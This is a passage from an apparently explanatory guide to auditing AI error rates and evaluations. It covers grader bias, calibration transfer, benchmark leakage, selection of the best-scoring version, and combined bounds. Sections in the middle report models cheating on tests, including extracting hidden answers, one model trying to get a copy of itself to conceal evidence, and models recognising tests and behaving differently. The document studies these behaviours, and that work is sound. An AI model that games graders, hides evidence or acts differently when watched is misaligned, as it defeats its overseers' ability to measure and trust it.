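| Flagged and checked | 700 | 825 | 1,525 | 46% |
| Not flagged | 1,050 | 7,425 | 8,475 | 12% |
| All | 1,750 | 8,250 | 10,000 | 17.5% |

The office will report an error rate of 46% if it counts only the checked answers. If it assumes that unflagged answers are right, it will report 7%, since it knows of 700 errors in 10,000 answers. Checking more flagged answers cannot bring either figure closer to 17.5%, just as rechecking only the benchmark items a model failed cannot reveal wrong answers that were marked correct.

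The adjusters can get the missing information with little extra work by also checking a random 200 of the unflagged answers. If they find 25 wrong, they can estimate that 12.5% of all 8,475 unflagged answers, or about 1,060, are wrong. Adding the 700 known errors gives an overall error rate of 17.6%, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

The auditor also needs the same 200 answers to judge the filter. If the adjusters check only flagged answers, the filter seems to catch every error, just as the grader would in a gold sample drawn only from answers it had marked wrong. Medical researchers call this *verification bias*, which arises when only patients with a positive screening result go on to the definitive test. To correct for it, the auditor counts each of the 200 answers as about 42 unflagged ones, which shows that the filter caught about 40% of the errors. Adding the 25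 new errors to the 700 without this weighting would put the rate at 97%.

Selecting answers by the assistant's own confidence distorts calibration in a similar way. Suppose the office sends only the least confident answers to an adjuster. In the earlier calibration example, the answers at 60% confidence were right 80% of the time. An auditor who saw only those would conclude that the assistant's confidence was too low and might raise it for every answer, even though the answers at 99% confidence were right only 94% of the time.

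Appeals are harder to correct for than a filter's flags because the office does not control who appeals. Suppose the assistant leads the office to refuse 1,000 claims, 200 claimants appeal, and 60 of them win. If wrongly refused claimants were no more likely to appeal than the others, 30% of all the refusals would be wrong. If they were three times as likely to appeal, 12.5% would be wrong. The appeals are consistent with both rates, and the office could tell which is right only by checking some of the refusals that nobody challenged. Claimants rarely challenge wrongful payments, so there the office has little to reweight and must check a sample of payments itself.

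### Moving a confidence correction to another task

An auditor who has corrected a system's confidence on one kind of question may want to use the same correction on another. Afrin and Shihab tested how often this works. They used 13 language models as graders. Each grader read a question, a reference answer and another model's answer, then gave the probability that the model's answer was correct. The questions came from eight tasks, 40 from each, including school mathematics, summarising conversations and writing code.

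The researchers fitted a correction on one task and applied it to another, for every ordered pair of tasks. With eight small graders, this gave 448 primary transfers. Adding four somewhat larger graders, one commercial model, and a repeat of the main experiment with answers from a different model brought the total to 1,176.

They compared several corrections. *Platt scaling* converts each stated confidence to log-odds, multiplies it by one number and adds another. Temperature scaling only multiplies, so it cannot move all the confidences up or down. These are the results for the primary transfers, where a negative change in the Brier score is an improvement:

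| Correction | Labels used to fit it | Average change in Brier score | Transfers where the score got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 24 from the old task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling, reweighted | 24 from the old task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 24 from the old task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | All seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
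| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

Afrin and Shihab compare the share of harmful transfers under borrowed Platt scaling (34%) with the share under temperature scaling on 16 new labels (9%). That comparison changes both the method and the labels. New labels reduced the share from 34% to 12% with Platt scaling, but only from 13% to 9% with temperature scaling, a difference well within the uncertainty. The choice of method therefore mattered about as much as where the labels came from.

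Platt scaling probably transfers badly because it learns how often answers were right on the old task. In a fifth of the fits, the multiplier was almost zero, so the correction gave nearly the same confidence to every answer, whatever the grader's output. If 90% of answers were right on the old task and 30% on the new one, that confidence would be far too high. Temperature scaling cannot cause this error, because it can at most pull a useless confidence towards 50%.

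That may also explain most of its success here. Before correction, the small graders' average Brier score was 0.414, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always giving 50% confidence. The best correction lowered it to about 0.243, only slightly better than 0.25. So after correction with the 16 labels, the confidences were no longer badly misleading, but they were still not very informative.

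Borrowed corrections did more damage to better graders, whose scores had more room to get worse. For the four larger models, whose uncorrected score was 0.299, borrowed Platt scaling made the score worse in 55% of transfers. It also made Claude Sonnet 4.5's confidences worse on average, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 new labels improved them and never made them worse in any transfer. Claude was the only commercial model and had only 56 transfers, so its result is weak evidence about recent systems in general.

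Reweighting the old task's labels to resemble the new task made no difference to the average result. Afrin and Shihab found a simpler explanation than a change in the graders' accuracy on the same kind of case. They had computed the weights with a classifier that compared the words in the questions, and it usually told the two tasks apart perfectly because the old task contained nothing that resembled the new one. Every old question therefore got about the same tiny probability of belonging to the new task, and after rescaling, the weights were nearly equal. A reader who didn't know this might be reassured by the median effective sample size, which was 23.9 out of 24.

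To check that their method could work, the researchers used the same data to build an artificial shift in which the old and new cases overlapped. Reweighting then lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, almost the same as with the exact weights. In another artificial test, where only the graders' accuracy at each level of confidence changed, no correction based on old labels helped. The experiment shows only that the real tasks did not overlap in the wording of their questions, and a different description of the questions might have revealed some overlap.

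One correction adjusts for a change in the share of right answers and needs no new labels. It helped in an artificial test where only that share changed. On the real transfers, it made the score worse 49% of the time, so the tasks evidently differed in other ways too.

Auditors sometimes treat a difference in accuracy between two tasks as a warning that a correction will not transfer. Afrin and Shihab show how this can mislead. Suppose a grader states 25% confidence in half the answers and 75% in the rest, and is calibrated on the old task. On a new task, the answers it rates at 25% might be right 75% of the time, and vice versa. Accuracy is 50% on both tasks, but the calibration error rises from zero to 50 points. In the experiment, the correlation between the accuracy difference and the harm from Platt scaling was 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 with answers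 from the second model. The grader's uncorrected Brier score on the 16 new labels better predicted how the corrected grader would perform.

They also devised a statistical test to prove that a borrowed correction fails on the new task. In simulations, it detected no failures with 256 labels and only 13% of them with 1,024. An auditor with only a few new labels should therefore use them to fit a new correction rather than to test the old one. Some new labels are necessary either way, because unlabelled cases alone cannot guarantee calibration.

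The experiment is small for the number of transfers it reports. The 448 primary transfers come from only 64 combinations of grader and task, and each result was tested on only 24 answers. The interval around the 9% runs from 0% to 24%, and the one around the 34% runs from 18% to 48%. All the graded answers came from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than those in ordinary use.

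Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) provide more evidence from image recognition in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on realistic changes, such as mammograms from a different scanner and tissue samples with a different stain. Methods designed to keep confidence accurate under such changes were not necessarily better than simple ones. For single models, the most effective step was to add a few unrelated pictures, such as photographs of textures, to the data used to fit the correction. But improving calibration on the changed images often made it worse on images of the original kind. The claims office could face the same trade-off if it fitted one correction to old and new policies together. With enough labels for each policy, it could fit a separate correction to each, since the staff know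 which policy they are asking about.

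## When the system has seen the test or recognises it

Suppose the claims office keeps its 1,000 audited questions as a standing test. The assistant's supplier then trains a new version on old case files that happen to contain a fifth of the routine questions and a fifth of the difficult ones, along with the adjusters' corrected answers. The new version gets all of those right. Across the whole test, it still gets 5% of routine questions and 30% of difficult ones wrong, so the reweighted error rate is 17.5%, as before. But all the errors are on the four-fifths of the questions it had not seen. It therefore gets 6.25% of new routine questions and 37.5% of new difficult ones wrong, so its error rate in daily use is about 21.9%.

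Reweighting cannot recover the missing 4.4 points because the leak causes a conditional shift, meaning that the assistant's accuracy on each kind of question differs between the test and daily use. A conditional shift also occurs when a developer releases whichever version happened to score best, when a system satisfies the grader without doing the task, and when a system detects a test and behaves differently. The auditor needs new evidence in each case, and the evidence that reveals a leak may reveal nothing about the other problems.

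### Test questions in the training data

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a way to catch some leaks directly. The researchers gave base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some models went on to write out other questions from the same test and their official answers, none of which had been in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a spelling mistake from the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%.

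The researchers then rescored four base models on 20 benchmarks, marking every reproduced question wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last. The final column below is derived from the paper's figures for ERNIE.

| Test | Questions reproduced | Reported score | Score with those marked wrong | Accuracy on the other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% |
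| OpenBookQA (science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86% |

The lower score is a minimum, because it assumes the model would have failed every question it reproduced. ERNIE did almost as well on the other questions. It may have memorised those too without reciting them, or it may be able to solve most of them anyway, and these scores cannot show which. The method also requires an exact match apart from spacing and capitals, so it would miss a model that had trained on paraphrased questions.

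The hidden part of a test sometimes leaks. In Terminal-Bench, a model works at a computer's command line and has to pass tests it cannot see. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and sets no limits on the voices, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, when asked to list its instructions, gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. While solving tasks normally, it stated hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. An automatic judge counted these cases, and a knowledgeable model could guess some of the rules. These results come from an attempt to replicate an earlier study by Schaeffer and Räuker, which provides stronger evidence. They edited a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule, and the model they tested kept applying the old rule.

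### Comparing old questions with new ones

Auditors usually look for leaks by writing new questions and checking whether the system does worse on them. The leakage paper compares 89 programming tasks with versions whose requirements or starting code had changed. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. Memorised solutions would explain such a fall, but the altered tasks might also be harder.

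*CoEval* (2026) shows how to allow for a difference in difficulty between two sets of questions. The researchers trained a small model to memorise 200 public science questions, then tested it on those and 100 new ones. They also tested the model before this training, and GPT-4o-mini.

| Model | Public questions | New questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model after memorising | 100% | 74% | 26 points |
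| Small model before memorising | 62.5% | 53% | 9.5 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.5% | 81% | 3.5 points |

Before it had memorised anything, the small model did about 10 points worse on the new questions than on the public ones. Subtracting that from the gap after memorising leaves about 16 points due to memorising. With only 100 new questions, the margin of error on that estimate is more than ten points either way. Using GPT-4o-mini's smaller gap as the baseline instead would have put the effect at 22.5 points. An auditor of a commercial model rarely has a copy of it that hasn't seen the public questions, and any other model used for comparison may have seen them too.

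The claims office could ask its adjusters to write 200 new questions in the same proportions as the old test. In the opening example, the assistant would get about 12.5% of them wrong instead of 10%. But the margin of error on 200 questions is about 4.6 points, so the office would probably miss the leak. This check works best when a system has memorised a large share of the test.

### NIST's withheld tests

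The other approach is to keep the questions secret from the start. NIST (2026) announced its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) on 27 July 2026. Organisations submit a task and a dataset that nobody else can access, and developers who volunteer submit models. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment, so no developer can train on the questions. The first three tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety.

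The programme is still small. In its road map, NIST (2026) describes a launch with three tests and results from one model, and says it eventually aims to have hundreds of tasks. It plans to publish each model's scores with their uncertainty. In its *FAQs*, NIST warns readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks. Secrecy keeps the questions out of training, but it does not make a test on microscope images any more relevant to an insurer's work. A secret test can also gradually lose its value if developers may submit as often as they like, because they can use each score to choose the next version.

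### Choosing the version with the best score

Suppose the supplier builds ten versions of the assistant, each with a true error rate of 10%, and tests them all on 1,000 questions. Chance alone will make some look better than others, and the supplier advertises the best. The expected size of the flattery is

e × s × √(1 − r)

where s is the standard error of one score, r is the correlation between the versions' scores, and e is the average of the highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.54. With a standard error of 0.95 points and independent scores, the best version would show an error rate of about 8.5%. If the scores had a correlation of 0.75, because similar versions tend to fail on the same questions, it would show about 9.3%.

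*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines how some developers could test many versions of a model privately on Chatbot Arena and publish only the winner. In its simulation, choosing the best of 20 versions raised the expected rating by about 50 points. On the usual rating scale, a model with a 50-point lead is expected to win about 57% of comparisons, rather than the 50% expected between equals. If the versions differ in quality, part of the gain is genuine, but the winning score does not show how much.

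Outsiders usually don't know how many versions a developer tried or how similar they were. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore calculate how many hidden versions there could be for a published lead to still hold, given each assumed correlation between the versions' scores. For example, a lead might hold if the developer tried up to 17 versions whose scores all had correlations of at least 0.56 with one another. They use 27 as a reference number because Meta reportedly tested that many versions of Llama 4 before a release.

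The correlation has to be between the versions' total scores, and it can differ greatly from how often the versions agree on individual questions. In one family of five small models, the correlation was 0.90 across all the questions pooled together but only 0.46 between total scores. The total gave equal weight to a large knowledge test and a much smaller mathematics test, and the mathematics test accounted for 91% of the chance variation.

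Yang and Chen examined 394 leads between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that 391 were too small to be statistically convincing, even if each developer had tried only one version. One of the other three was no longer convincing if the developer had tried three or more versions. On that leaderboard, then, hidden selection among versions mattered less than random error.

The organisers of a test can limit submissions, but a developer can still use a similar test elsewhere to choose between versions. Yang and Chen's guarantee also does not cover versions that a developer builds in response to earlier scores. It is safer to choose a version using one set of questions and report its score on questions that were not used to choose it. The claims office needs the same precaution if it tries ten prompts on its own audit questions and keeps the best.

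### Passing without doing the task

A system can also get a high score by exploiting the way the test works. Suppose someone leaves the answer key in a folder that the claims assistant can search. The logs of a 1,000-question test show that it opened the key on 100 questions and got them all right. It got 90 of the other 900 wrong. The office could report an error rate of 19%, 10% or 9%, depending on whether it counts those 100 answers as wrong, leaves them out or counts them as right.

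METR (2026), a nonprofit group that evaluates AI models, faced this choice when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. METR reports a 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). It does not measure how long the model itself can run. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

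| Treatment of cheating | Claims assistant's error rate | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | METR's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 19% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 10% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | 9% | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. The resulting score estimates how often the system succeeds by permitted means when it behaves as it did in the test. This figure is useful to an office that would reject any answer obtained by cheating. It may understate what the system can do, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating.

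Leaving the runs out gives a sound estimate of honest ability only if the system would have done as well on those tasks as on others of similar difficulty. If the claims assistant opens the key mainly when it is stuck, 10% is too low. For GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving them out also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a long time horizon. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

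If cheating counts as success, the score estimates how often the system can get the grader's approval by any means. That might interest someone studying how well a model can break tests, but it is weak evidence of software skill. The result was also far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

The claims office at least knows that the assistant's error rate without the key would be between 9% and 19% on these questions, because the assistant could have got anywhere from none to all of the 100 wrong. METR's range is too wide to be much use. The time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, and METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. It therefore called none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of others, but based this on the long-term trend and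 other test scores OpenAI had shared. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

### Reading the runs that passed

METR's treatment of cheating depended on finding it. A run that cheats successfully is scored as a pass, so the evaluator should read a random sample of passed runs, including the commands the system gave and the files it opened. If the reader recognises every case of cheating and finds none in 300 passed runs, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of passes involve cheating.

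Outside evaluators often can't read enough of a model's reasoning to tell whether it recognised a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that meet the letter of a task but not its purpose. The researchers had only limited access to most of the models' reasoning. They found very few remarks about being tested, but they think it likely that models sometimes recognise a test without writing so. OpenAI gave METR the full reasoning text for GPT-5.6 Sol and told it of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. Even with the full text, METR worries that later models could show less misconduct because they have learned to avoid detection.

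Once the evaluator knows how the system cheated, removing the opportunity and running the task again is better than arguing about the score. The claims office could delete the answer key and repeat the 100 questions.

### Recognising a test

*Evaluation awareness* usually means a model's recognition that it is being tested, but researchers measure several things under that name. A model may be able to tell a test from real use when asked, or it may mention unprompted, while working, that it might be in a test. Neither affects a score unless the model behaves differently as a result.

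In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 OpenAI paper, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured the first two in GPT-5.2. They gave finished conversations to separate copies of the model and asked whether each conversation was a test. They also used automatic monitors to search the model's original reasoning for statements that this was a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), and for any reasoning about graders or oversight. The simulated conversations in the table are real ones in which the model wrote a new reply to the user's last message.

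| Conversations | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoning about graders or oversight | Reasoning that this was an alignment test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% | 0.018% |
| Simulated use | 5.1% | 0.08% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% | 26.8% |
| SWE-bench (programming) | 100% | 29% | 0% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 1.5% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 could identify almost every competition problem as a test, but it reasoned about graders or oversight on only 1.5% of them. It seemed to rely on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. Some real conversations also looked like tests, often because users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

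Training can make models mention tests more often. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a joint post from Apollo Research and OpenAI, traces this through part of the training of OpenAI's o3. This stage came before any safety training and used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to improve the model's abilities. When researchers ran the same alignment tests on earlier and later versions of the model, the share of runs in which it reasoned that this was an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, a result from the two organisations' September 2025 study. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero. The training included no alignment tests, so the model had not simply learned to recognise ones it had practised on.

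A model might also detect a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a pattern in the internal activity of six open models that would separate test questions from ordinary chat. In every model, at least one layer separated the two with an AUROC above 0.7. On 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, however, at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no indication that the prompt might be a test. The internal pattern barely predicted which answers gave one, and in four of the six models a random pattern could correlate with those answers better. The internal pattern may partly reflect the difference in style between benchmark questions and chat, so it is weak evidence that a model has detected a test when its answer doesn't mention one.

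### Does recognition change behaviour?

Schoen and Nitishinskaya's results show why counting remarks about tests cannot answer this. In one scenario, the model fills in a private survey about its goals and must then give a copy to a safety board. During training it reasoned more and more about oversight, but the rate of misconduct ended close to where it began. The results for two other scenarios compare the end of this training stage with the released model:

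| Scenario | Reasoning about graders or oversight | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| A high score would block the model's release | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Accurate records would bring a penalty | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

Both measures rose in one scenario and fell in the other, but the later training changed much else about the model, so these figures cannot show that the change in one measure caused the change in the other. The researchers also cannot yet tell whether the measures fell in the second scenario because the model became more honest or because it learned not to write down its thoughts about oversight.

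Experiments that change only the model's recognition of the test are more informative, and their results are mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several. In the September 2025 study, adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models took covert actions. A 2026 study of open models found that similar edits had small effects at most. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) altered models' internal activity and found significant effects on safety behaviour, though the effects differed between models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an experiment on whether models comply with requests more often when they think developers are observing them. Compliance rates differed by more than one percentage point in only five of 25 models.

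Recognition is therefore a warning that a score may be wrong, but evaluators cannot assume by how much or in which direction. Heidari and colleagues cite a case from an Anthropic system card in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. That was reasonable for an evaluator with no measure of how recognising the test affected the model's behaviour.

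The claims office could measure the effect directly by putting the same 200 questions to the assistant twice, once as a labelled test and once through the staff's ordinary screen, mixed with real work. Suppose the assistant gets 12 questions wrong only on the ordinary screen and 2 wrong only in the test. If the setting made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 80 trials. The office would have good evidence that its test understates the error rate, by about five percentage points. If the assistant could still recognise the auditor's questions on the ordinary screen, the comparison would miss part of the effect.

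### Testing on conversations from actual use

The best protection against recognition is to test on material from actual use. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations that users had allowed OpenAI to use, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. An unreleased model then wrote the next reply, and an automatic grader checked the reply for 20 kinds of misconduct. After the model's release, the researchers applied the same grader to its conversations with users and compared the rates of misconduct.

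For the kinds of misconduct that changed in frequency by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparisons. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7. Predicting the rate itself was harder. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts beat a simple assumption that nothing had changed since the previous model for only 11 of the 20 kinds, and they were no better than that assumption overall. The researchers fixed these forecasts after the model's release but before they saw the results.

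The worst forecast was for a behaviour called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum and behaves as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. The largest errors came mostly from technical differences between the simulation and the real product, and less from using conversations from an older model.

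Because the same grader marked both sets of replies, any misconduct it always misses would be absent from both the forecast and the result, and the forecast would still look accurate. The method also tests only one reply at a time and is unlikely to find a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. An unreleased model cannot safely use tools to send real emails or change real files, so for programming work the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. When the imitating model had access to the original conversation, the code and records of past tool use, a model asked to pick out the real run did no better than chance.

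Outsiders do not have access to OpenAI's conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The estimates from WildChat were typically within about a factor of three of the real rates. For the six kinds of misconduct most closely tied to tools and long tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others, probably because WildChat consists mostly of short chats.

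The claims office is in a better position, since it owns its log. Before it adopts a new version of the assistant, it can run a random sample of last month's questions through it and have the adjusters mark the answers. That sample also has the right mix of routine and difficult questions. The office should draw new questions each time, because after one use the supplier may have trained on the old ones or chosen a version by its score on them.

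## Combining the corrections into one claim about the system

The claims office's reported error rate of 10% is too low for at least two reasons. The grader was lenient, and the validation data had too few difficult questions. Correcting only for the grader raises the rate to 13.8%, and correcting only for the question mix raises it to 17.5%. Correcting for both raises it to 26.7%. This increase is larger than the two separate increases combined because most of the errors the grader misses are on difficult questions, which reweighting counts more heavily.

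### The combined calculation

The auditor first corrects each kind of question for the grader's mistakes. Written in terms of errors, the Rogan–Gladen correction is

true error rate = (share marked wrong − (1 − sensitivity)) / J

With a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.60, J is 0.58. The corrected rate is (5% − 2%) / 0.58, or 5.2%, for routine questions and (30% − 2%) / 0.58, or 48.3%, for difficult ones. The auditor then weights each kind by its share of actual use. Suppose, as before, that the audit missed questions about farm policies, which make up a tenth of the staff's questions, and that the rest are split equally between routine and difficult ones.

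| Step | Routine | Difficult | Farm | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's marks, audit's mix | 5% | 30% | Not audited | 10% |
| Correct for the grader | 5.2% | 48.3% | Not audited | 13.8% |
| Reweight to equal shares | 5.2% | 48.3% | Left out | 26.7% |
| Include farm questions | 5.2% | 48.3% | 0% to 100% | 24% to 34% |

The last row leaves out sampling error. If the gold sample has 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the 26.7% has a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the error rate on routine and difficult questions could be from 19% to 35%. Adding the farm questions widens the range to 17% to 41%. The interval around the original figure was 8.3% to 12.0%.

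The same bounds apply to calibration. An assistant that always stated 90% confidence would be overconfident by 14 to 24 points, before sampling error.

### What the calculation assumes

| Assumption | How the office could check it |
|---|---|
| The adjusters' gold labels are right | Plant errors among the answers they mark |
| The grader errs at the same rates on both kinds of question | Measure sensitivity and specificity for each kind |
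| Within each kind, the audited answers are like those in daily use | Mark a new random sample from the log |
| The shares of routine, difficult and farm questions are right | Sort a larger random sample of logged questions |
| The assistant has not seen the questions and does not recognise a test | Put new questions through the staff's ordinary screen |
| The answers are independent | Count the policies behind them and use a clustered standard error |

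A failure of the last assumption only makes the margin too narrow. The others can move the estimate itself.

The second is the most doubtful, since a question that is hard for the assistant may be hard for the grader too. Suppose the adjusters drew their gold cases at random from the audit's mix of questions and found that the grader caught 60% of the wrong rulings. That figure averages over the two kinds, and very different pairs of specificities produce it:

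| Specificity, routine | Specificity, difficult | Error rate, routine | Error rate, difficult | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 52.6% | 3.4% | 55.3% | 29.4% |
| 60% | 60% | 5.2% | 48.3% | 26.7% |
| 45% | 70.2% | 7.0% | 41.1% | 24.0% |

The error rate over the audited answers is 13.8% in all three rows, so an office that needs only that figure could ignore the difference. The difference matters after reweighting, because the rows divide the errors differently between a kind of question whose weight falls and one whose weight rises. The grader's sensitivity could also vary by kind of question. If it rejected 10% of right rulings on difficult questions instead of 2%, the corrected error rate on those questions would be 40%.

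The adjusters can estimate how specificity varies with difficulty, without collecting more gold labels, by recording the kind of question beside each one. About 70 of their 100 wrong rulings would be on difficult questions, which is enough to estimate specificity on those questions to within about 11 points. The 30 or so on routine questions would give a much rougher estimate, but even large changes in specificity barely change the estimated error rate on routine questions.

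### Bounds that need no assumption about the missing cases

The farm questions could have any error rate from 0% to 100%. If u is the share of questions that nobody has audited and e is the error rate on the rest, the overall rate lies between

(1 − u) × e and (1 − u) × e + u

The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind from around 1990 for surveys and social programmes with missing outcomes. Their width is always u, here 10 points, and auditing additional routine or difficult questions does not narrow them.

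The same reasoning shows how much random sampling narrows the possible error rate. Suppose the assistant gave 20,000 answers, the office audited 1,000, and the grader correctly identified 100 errors and made no mistakes on the rest. If nobody knew how those 1,000 were chosen, the other 19,000 might all be right or all be wrong, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 95.5%. Choosing the 1,000 at random rules out nearly all of that range.

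An auditor can narrow the bounds by assuming something about the farm questions.

| Assumption about farm questions | Overall error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 24.1% to 34.1% |
| At least as many errors as on routine questions | 24.6% to 34.1% |
| Between routine and difficult | 24.6% to 28.9% |
| The same as the other questions together | 26.7% |

Manski calls the trade-off the law of decreasing credibility: the stronger the assumptions, the fewer people will believe the conclusion. The assumption in the second row is easy to accept, since farm policies are unlikely to be easier than a broken window, but it narrows the range only a little. The assumption in the third row narrows the range most and is much easier to dispute, because an assistant that has never handled a farm policy could do worse on them than on anything in the audit. The last row gives a single figure without showing that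 someone chose it. An office that prefers one of the narrower ranges should publish the first row beside it, so that readers can see how much of the precision came from the assumption.

### How wrong an assumption can be before the conclusion changes

Suppose the office may use the assistant only if its error rate is below 30%. Leaving the farm questions aside, the estimate of 26.7% meets this limit. The office can use a *tipping-point analysis* to find how far each input would have to move before the estimate reached 30%, and then check whether the evidence rules that value out. Statisticians use this method in clinical trials to find how badly patients who dropped out would have to have done to overturn a result.

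For specificity, the auditor solves

(17.5% − 2%) / (specificity + 0.98 − 1) = 30%

which gives 53.7%. If the grader catches fewer than about 54% of wrong rulings, the assistant is over the limit. The adjusters found that it caught 60 out of 100, and the Wilson interval for that result runs from 50% to 69%. The tipping point lies inside it, so the data do not show that the assistant meets the limit. They do not show that it fails either.

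| Input | Value used | Limit passed if | What the evidence allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 60% | Below 54% | 50% to 69% |
| Difficult answers marked wrong | 30% | Above 34% | 24% to 37% |
| Difficult share of questions | 50% | Above 58% | 43% to 57%, from sorting 200 logged questions |
| Sensitivity | 98% | Never | Even 100% would give only 29.2% |
| Error rate on farm questions | Unknown | Above 59% | Anything |

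The farm row takes those questions back into account, at a tenth of actual use.

Changing one input at a time can make a conclusion look safer than it is. If specificity were 56%, the error rate would be 28.7%, and if difficult questions made up 54% of use, it would be 28.5%. Either change alone keeps the error rate under the limit, but together they raise it to 30.6%, which is over the limit. An auditor should therefore also test plausible combinations, especially of inputs that could share a cause. For example, a month of unusually complicated claims would bring more difficult questions and might also make the grader more lenient.

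### Which label to buy next

If the senior adjusters can mark another 200 answers, they could check the grader on a random selection, mark all the audited difficult answers by hand, or start on the farm questions. The final range for the overall error rate, including sampling error, is currently 24 points wide. The table gives its width under each option, assuming that about half of the farm answers are wrong, which is the worst case for precision.

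| New work | Width of the final range |
|---|---|
| No new labels | 24 points |
| 200 answers chosen at random, to check the grader | 23 points |
| The grader marks 1,800 more difficult answers | 21 points |
| The adjusters mark the 200 audited difficult answers | 18 points |
| The adjusters mark 200 farm answers | 14 points |
| The adjusters mark 150 difficult and 50 farm answers | 9 points |

Checking more of the grader's rulings at random helps least, though most offices would probably think of it first. Most randomly selected answers are right and routine, so checking 200 would turn up only about 28 wrong rulings. Marking the difficult answers by hand helps more because the adjusters' labels then replace the grader's on the questions where its mistakes matter most. For difficult questions, at least, the office also no longer has to assume that the grader errs alike on both kinds.

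A small number of farm labels would remove most of the 10-point gap. Fifty would give the farm error rate only to within about 14 points, but farm questions are a tenth of the total, so this adds less than 1.5 points to the overall uncertainty. After the first few dozen, more farm labels would help much less than more labels for difficult questions.

An office starting a new audit in which people mark every answer can use the statistician Jerzy Neyman's 1934 rule. The number of labels for each kind of answer should be proportional to its share of use multiplied by the standard deviation of its results, √(e(1 − e)), where e is its error rate. With the estimates above and a guessed error rate of 50% for farm questions, every 100 labels should include about 60 difficult answers, 27 routine ones and 13 farm ones. If one kind takes longer to mark than the others, its number should be divided by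 the square root of how many times longer it takes.

All this makes the estimate more precise, but it may still not be enough to tell whether the assistant meets the 30% limit. If the farm error rate turned out to be about 27%, the best plan in the table would give an interval of roughly 22% to 31%. Lowering the top of the interval to 30% would take about 550 new labels, about 450 of them on difficult questions. Even then, if the true error rate were 26.7%, the assistant would have only about a 50% chance of passing. An office that knows this in advance may decide to improve the assistant on difficult questions instead of measuring it again.

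The office should choose the number of labels before looking at the results, because an auditor who keeps adding labels until the claim passes will eventually pass an assistant that does not meet the limit.

### When a validation expires

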